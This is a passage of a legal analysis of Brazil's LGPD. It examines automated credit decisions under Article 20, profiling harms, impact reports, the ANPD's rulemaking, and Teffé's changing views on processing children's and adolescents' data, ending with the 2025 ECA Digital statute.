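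If the lender cites trade secrecy and refuses to explain the role of the postcode, the ANPD may conduct an audit under § 2. The ANPD could compare loan refusal rates for applicants with similar finances in different neighbourhoods. Comparing the rates by race would be harder because Article 11 limits the use of sensitive data.

The power has other limits. Under § 2, the ANPD "may" audit but doesn't have to, and the provision covers discrimination, not ordinary errors. A finding against the lender would not in itself get Ana her loan. If the lender gives a vague answer without mentioning secrecy, § 2 does not apply, although the ANPD's general inspection powers also include audits. To protect trade secrets, Brazilian industry's 2019 legislative agenda recommended removing the § 2 audit power.

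If a loan officer had instead studied the application and used the score as only one consideration, Ana would have no rights under Article 20. She could still ask to see and correct her data, and the ban on unlawful or abusive discrimination would still apply to the lender.

### Profiles and harm to groups

In the thesis, Teffé examines both individual refusals and the profiles used to make them. She objects to decisions based on analyses people have not been told about and criteria they cannot see. An algorithm's results can increase prejudice and inequality, depending on how developers program it and choose its data. Teffé and Medon similarly conclude that the data matter at least as much as the algorithm itself.

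Drawing on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of European data protection authorities, Teffé adds that a profile can trap people in a category. If a service shows them only the books, music or news it associates with that category, they have less freedom to choose something else. Profiles can also reinforce stereotypes, make inaccurate predictions and lead companies to deny people goods or services.

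These harms often affect groups. Teffé quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that most people are targeted as members of a group, such as the owners of a certain car or the residents of a certain postcode. Floridi calls it a dangerous fallacy to think that protecting data that identify individuals automatically protects the group.

Article 20 is poorly suited to this problem because it depends on individual requests. Ana knows the lender refused her, but she cannot see that it also refused most of her neighbours. Someone who never receives an offer may not know there was a decision to challenge.

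Teffé therefore emphasises collective remedies. The LGPD allows collective lawsuits and compensation for collective harm, and Teffé wants more organisations to be able to bring such cases. She also points to settlements with public prosecutors. In January 2019 the online retailer Netshoes agreed to pay R$500,000 after a leak exposed the data of almost two million customers. That case concerned security, and a leak is easier to prove than a biased model. To show that a lender's model disadvantages a neighbourhood, prosecutors would need the lender's records, and would probably face the same trade secrecy claims as Ana.

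### Duties before the decision

People can use Article 20 only after a system has made a decision about them. Teffé's thesis also discusses privacy by design and the impact report as ways to prevent harm earlier. She develops them for sensitive data, but neither is limited to it.

Privacy by design means that developers consider data protection from the start of a project and throughout its life, so that people are protected even if they do nothing. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy commissioner in Ontario, Canada, developed the concept in the 1990s. Teffé's technical examples include collecting less data, replacing names with artificial identifiers as early as possible, encrypting data, and using tools that make the criteria for decisions transparent. These transparency tools matter most for Article 20. A lender can answer Ana's questions if it records which factors determined each score, but may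 be unable to if it buys an opaque model.

Article 25 of the GDPR applies this duty to all of the regulation's data protection principles and also requires controllers to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. Teffé finds the Brazilian version in Article 46, § 2 of the LGPD, which requires controllers to apply protective measures from the design stage. However, Article 46 is mostly about security, such as preventing unauthorised access and loss, and it covers unfair models only through its final reference to any "inadequate or unlawful" processing. Teffé's broad reading is reasonable, but a lender could argue that the article requires it to secure its data, not to make its model explainable.

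For the impact report, Teffé cites guidance from the British regulator that breaks the equivalent European assessment into steps. The organisation describes the processing, considers whether to consult others, assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and measures against them, records the outcome and builds it into the project. If Ana's lender had done this before launching its model, it would have had to consider whether it needed postcodes and how using them would affect applicants from poorer areas.

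Teffé considers the report good practice, especially for high-risk processing, but says that controllers generally don't have to write one unless the ANPD orders it. The LGPD does not list which operations are high-risk. Teffé argues that the ANPD should look at the nature of the processing, the information involved and the people it concerns, and not mainly at the size of the organisation. This makes sense for automated decisions, since a small firm can use a model to reject thousands of people.

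The impact report does little to inform individuals. Article 38 lets the ANPD demand the report, again subject to trade secrets, but does not entitle applicants to a copy. A lender could therefore identify the risk of discrimination in its report without Ana ever finding out.

### The ANPD's rules and the AI bill

The LGPD leaves the details of Article 20 to the ANPD, which included the subject in the AI item of its regulatory agenda for 2025–2026. Its consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and received contributions from 124 participants, 56% of whom said they were answering for an organisation that processes personal data. The ANPD summarised the answers in Technical Note 12/2025, which does not set out the regulator's own position.

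The note records agreement that human review is necessary when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, but it lists compulsory human review as the main point of disagreement. The consensus therefore seems to be that human review is desirable, but there is no agreement that the law requires it. One participant warned the ANPD against creating an expectation of human oversight that has no basis in the LGPD. This is a serious objection to a rule requiring a person in every case. The ANPD has more freedom to define "solely", to specify what adequate information includes, and to require that a review be able to change the result.

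Congress could settle the question more directly through Bill 2338/2023, a proposed general law on AI that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would give people affected by high-risk AI systems the right to an explanation, the right to contest decisions, and a right to human review that depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Because these rights would apply only to high-risk systems, the meaning of "review" in Article 20 would still matter for every other automated decision. Some participants in the consultation wanted the ANPD to wait for the bill before setting its own limits on AI systems that use sensitive data or data about children and older people.

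## Data about children and adolescents

Article 14 of the LGPD sets special rules for minors' personal data. Teffé has written on the subject since at least 2019, when Revista dos Tribunais' *Caderno Especial* published her article on children's data and consent. She covers it more fully in a chapter on minors' sensitive data in *Privacidade e Proteção de Dados de Crianças e Adolescentes* (2021), which she co-edited with Laterça, Fernandes and others. A second version of the chapter appears in the book's revised edition (2024), which she co-edited with Fernandes and Branco.

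In both versions, Teffé describes today's minors as the most observed generation in history. Data about them can begin with an app their mother uses during pregnancy and grow with every photo their parents post. Teffé wants the law to protect both the child and the adult the child will become, because an old record could make it harder to get an internship or a loan.

### What Article 14 requires

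Under Brazil's 1990 Statute of the Child and Adolescent, a child is someone under 12 and an adolescent is someone aged 12 to 17. The LGPD uses both words without defining them, so lawyers apply these ages. Social networks usually admit users in Brazil from the age of 13, because a US privacy law of 1998 treats anyone younger as a child.

The first sentence of Article 14 requires anyone who processes data about children or adolescents to do so in their best interests, a standard Brazil took from the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The UN committee that oversees the convention treats the standard as a right that minors can rely on directly, a principle for choosing between possible readings of a law, and a rule of procedure for decisions that affect them. The Brazilian Constitution also requires families, society and the state to give minors' rights "absolute priority".

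Article 14 then sets stricter rules for children only. Processing their data requires specific and highlighted consent from at least one parent or legal guardian, and the controller must make reasonable efforts to check that the consent came from that person. A child's own consent is not valid. A controller may collect a child's data without parental consent only to contact the parents, if it uses the data once and does not store them, or to protect the child. It may not pass the data to a third party without parental consent in either case.

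Controllers also may not require children to provide more information than is strictly necessary to join a game, app or other activity. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, welcomes this limit because neither children nor adults read terms of use.

### Which legal grounds apply to children

Article 14 leaves open whether parental consent is the only ordinary ground for processing a child's data or one of several. In her 2021 chapter, Teffé identifies at least three interpretations of the article.

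The strictest reading is that a controller needs parental consent unless one of the two exceptions applies. The wording of the law strongly supports this, since processing "must" take place with consent. The exceptions also support it, because a controller that could use any ground in Article 7 would hardly need special permission to contact a child's parents once. But this reading can have bad results for children. A parent could stop a school from keeping records it is legally required to keep, or refuse the use of a child's data in a public education programme meant to help that child.

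Others accept more grounds, but only those that Article 11 provides for sensitive data. Isabella Henriques, Marina Pita and Pedro Hartung, whom Teffé quotes at length, argue that the law should treat all data about minors as sensitive because they are still developing and are easier to manipulate. They also point out that Article 14 requires the same "specific and highlighted" consent as Article 11.

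Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuição à Tomada de Subsídios sobre Tratamento de Dados de Crianças* (2022), a submission written with a committee of the São Paulo bar, put this view to the ANPD. The regulator was consulting on the question, and its preliminary study had favoured allowing minors' data to be processed on the grounds in Article 7. The submission mainly argues that Article 14 is unclear and must be interpreted in minors' best interests, so the ANPD has to choose the reading that protects them most. Data Privacy Brasil thinks that is the reading with the shorter list of grounds. It objects most to legitimate interest, which it says favours the controller by definition, and to credit protection, which it says serves the market.

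The objection to credit protection is convincing, since it is hard to think of a case where scoring a child's credit would benefit the child. The objection to legitimate interest goes too far. Companies already cannot rely on that ground when the data subject's rights prevail, and some uses of it are harmless or useful. An educational app might analyse crash reports to fix a fault that keeps closing a pupil's exercises. Under the Article 11 list, the company would probably have to ask every parent first. A shorter list of grounds therefore does not always serve children better, although it stops companies from being the first to judge whether their interests are compatible with a child's.

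Teffé takes the broadest view, reading Article 14 as regulating consent rather than replacing the other grounds. Article 7 therefore applies to a minor's ordinary data and Article 11 to sensitive data, always subject to the minor's best interests. Her 2021 chapter quotes an article she wrote with Elora Fernandes, in which they treat the two exceptions in Article 14 as additions to the general grounds. Their examples of grounds that can benefit children are public policies on health and education, legal duties, the protection of life, and health care. Teffé also points to the GDPR, under which consent is not the only ground for processing children's data.

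These examples are a good argument against the consent-only reading. They are much weaker against Data Privacy Brasil's position, because Article 11 contains versions of all four grounds. Teffé and Data Privacy Brasil disagree instead about the grounds that appear only in Article 7, chiefly legitimate interest and credit protection, and Teffé's position on those has shifted.

### From 2021 to 2024

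In 2021, Teffé wrote that Articles 7 and 11 could apply to minors "with some limitations", and expressed reservations about legitimate interest and credit protection. It is unclear whether she meant to exclude those two grounds or only restrict them. If she meant to exclude them, her position was close to that of people who wanted only the Article 11 grounds. She also warned that arguing for the wider list of grounds might seem riskier for children than for adolescents, because the paragraph on parental consent refers specifically to children.

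The 2024 version keeps the main argument but drops the phrase "with some limitations" and the reservations. The warning about children moves to a footnote. The impact report was "essential" in 2021 for anyone who wanted to widen the legal grounds, but is now one of several important tools. Teffé does not explain these changes, but two developments between the two versions had strengthened her position. In May 2022, jurists at a Federal Justice Council meeting adopted Enunciado 684, which states that Article 14 does not exclude the other legal grounds. In May 2023, the ANPD published its own statement, which allows controllers to process data about children and adolescents on any ground in Article 7 or Article 11, provided that the minor's best interests prevail in the particular case.

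Teffé quotes both statements in support, and her 2024 position on the choice of grounds matches the ANPD's. The regulator had rejected the restriction that Data Privacy Brasil asked for. It also went further than Teffé had in 2021, since its statement makes no exception for legitimate interest or credit protection. All the protection now depends on the best-interests assessment, which the controller carries out first and the ANPD may never see. This makes the impact report more important than under the narrower reading, but Teffé's second version oddly gives it less emphasis.

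### Can adolescents consent for themselves?

The paragraph on parental consent does not mention adolescents. In both versions of the chapter, Teffé tentatively suggests that lawmakers meant to let them consent to the processing of their own data. As in her article with Tepedino, she notes that thousands of adolescents already use social media and that the law may simply have recognised a practice that society accepts. Brazilian law already lets older adolescents do some things without a parent's assistance, such as voting or making a will. Caitlin Mulholland and Mariana Palmeira, in Fernandes and colleagues, likewise conclude that only the best-interests rule in Article 14 extends to adolescents, who can consent within its limits.

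Henriques, Pita and Hartung disagree and apply the Civil Code, under which parents represent minors until they are 16 and assist them from 16 to 18. A parent would have to consent for a 14-year-old and together with a 17-year-old. They think it would make no sense for the best-interests standard to leave adolescents with less protection than children.

The wording of Article 14 supports Teffé's reading, because it names adolescents in its first sentence and leaves them out of the next paragraph. But she sees a practical weakness in this reading, since many adolescents do not understand how companies make money from their data, which casts doubt on the consent they give in terms of use. She proposes considering each person's maturity as well as their age. A court can assess maturity case by case, but a platform with millions of young users cannot, and in practice will need a fixed age.

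The ANPD has been more cautious about social networks. In August 2023 it sent TikTok's owner, ByteDance, a technical note asking it to keep out users under 13 and to ensure that a guardian represents or assists anyone under 18 who joins. This doesn't necessarily contradict Teffé. Joining a network means entering into a contract, which is subject to the Civil Code's age rules, and someone may be able to consent to data processing without being able to enter into the contract alone. However, a 15-year-old opening an account consents to the processing and accepts the contract on the same screen.

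### Sensitive data, schools and advertising

Teffé's 2021 chapter applied the idea of highly sensitive data to minors, including the health data of those with disabilities. The 2024 chapter drops the label and relies on the data subject's hypervulnerability instead. It cites an April 2024 statement, adopted by jurists at a federal court meeting in Rio de Janeiro, that calls for stronger protection of data about children, adolescents, older people and people with disabilities.

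Teffé asks controllers to document how they use, share and delete minors' sensitive data, to build in privacy from the start, and to write an impact report. Controllers who doubt they need a piece of information should not collect it, and should delete it if they already have it. The ANPD suggests using its high-risk test for small organisations to decide when an impact report is needed, and large-scale processing of minors' data would meet that test.

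Two European school cases in Teffé's chapter illustrate the problem with relying on consent. In one, the Swedish regulator fined a municipality about €20,000 in 2019 after a school used facial recognition to record attendance in one class. The school had obtained consent, but the regulator held it invalid because of the imbalance of power between the school and its pupils. It also found that the school should have carried out a proper impact assessment.

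In the other case, a primary school in Gdańsk used fingerprints to check which pupils had paid for lunch. The parents of all 680 children in the system had consented in writing. Four other pupils could show a card or give their name instead, but they had to wait until everyone else had gone in. In 2020 the Polish regulator fined the school 20,000 złoty and ordered it to erase the fingerprints. It considered the system disproportionate because a card served the same purpose. This reasoning applies well to Brazil, because even valid parental consent would not make it necessary to fingerprint a child for lunch, and the best-interests rule applies whatever the legal ground for using the data.

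Teffé argues from the principle of non-discrimination that minors need protection from biased or false data and from profiles built to target advertising. She also describes a Dutch code for designers of digital services that includes a principle against profiling children. She does not derive a general ban on profiling minors from the LGPD. In another chapter of the 2024 collection, Henriques, Hartung and Marina Meira derive a ban for advertising, arguing that Brazilian law already forbids directing any advertising at children under 12 and forbids using personal data to target advertising at adolescents.

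### A doll that listens

Connected toys raise most of these issues. Teffé worries about toys that send data to third parties, record visitors, slip advertising into play, or give hackers access to the home.

A doll for seven-year-olds that answers questions might record the child's voice and send the audio to the manufacturer, whose software turns it into text and generates a reply. The manufacturer might also want to keep the recordings to train its speech model and predict which toys the child will want next.

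The manufacturer's safest legal ground for generating replies is specific consent from a parent. The contract ground fits badly even on the ANPD's broad reading, because the parent bought the doll and the child is not a party to the sale. If the doll creates a voiceprint to tell the child from her brother, it is processing biometric data, and Article 11 applies. Article 11 may also apply without a voiceprint, since a child who talks to the doll about her medicine or her family's prayers is disclosing sensitive information. Where Article 11 applies, the manufacturer cannot rely on legitimate interest under any of the three readings.

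Consent to the replies does not cover training the model, a separate purpose that needs its own consent. A parent's agreement also does not settle whether the training is in the child's best interests. A permanent archive of a child's private conversations is hard to justify, even if, as the manufacturer could argue, a better model would understand children better. It is especially hard to justify if recordings from paid adult volunteers or synthetic speech would do. The case for the advertising profile is weaker still, because it uses the child's trust in the doll to sell her things.

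Under the ban on demanding unnecessary data, the doll should listen only when the child presses a button, and the manufacturer should delete the audio once the doll has replied. The manufacturer has no reason to collect the child's location or contacts. The doll must still talk to her if her parents refuse to let the manufacturer use the recordings for training.

In an earlier article quoted in the chapter, Teffé and Carlos Affonso Souza raised the harder question of what happens when a visiting friend talks to the toy. The friend's parents have not consented, and the exceptions in Article 14 do not cover conversation with a doll. If parental consent is the only ordinary legal ground for processing children's data, the manufacturer breaks the law whenever a friend speaks to the doll. The ANPD's reading could allow the processing under legitimate interest, as long as the doll handles the friend's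 voice only for a moment, makes no voiceprint and keeps nothing. This is a better result than banning the toy from playdates, but it depends on the manufacturer deleting the audio, which neither family can check.

### The 2025 digital statute

Law 15.211, known as the ECA Digital, now settles some of these questions without a best-interests assessment. Brazil adopted it in September 2025, and it is now in force. It applies to digital products and services aimed at minors or likely to attract them, and forbids companies to use profiling or emotional analysis to target advertising at children or adolescents. The doll's manufacturer therefore could not build its advertising profile even if the parents agreed. Henriques, Meira and Hartung had argued for a similar result under the older laws, but a regulator can now enforce it without first having to establish what "best interests" means.

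Under the statute, services that are unsuitable for minors can also no longer rely on users' own declarations that they are adults. Social networks must link the accounts of users up to the age of 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. The statute doesn't change the wording of Article 14, so the LGPD can still be read, as Teffé reads it, to let adolescents consent to data processing. But that reading now matters less on social networks, because a 14-year-old can no longer have an account without a parent's or guardian's involvement.

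The ANPD enforces the new law and put minors' data on its regulatory agenda for 2025–2026. The choice between legal grounds still matters where the new law doesn't apply. The law covers services that companies supply remotely and at a user's request, so a fingerprint reader in a school canteen would probably fall outside it, and pupils would have to rely on Articles 11 and 14 of the LGPD.
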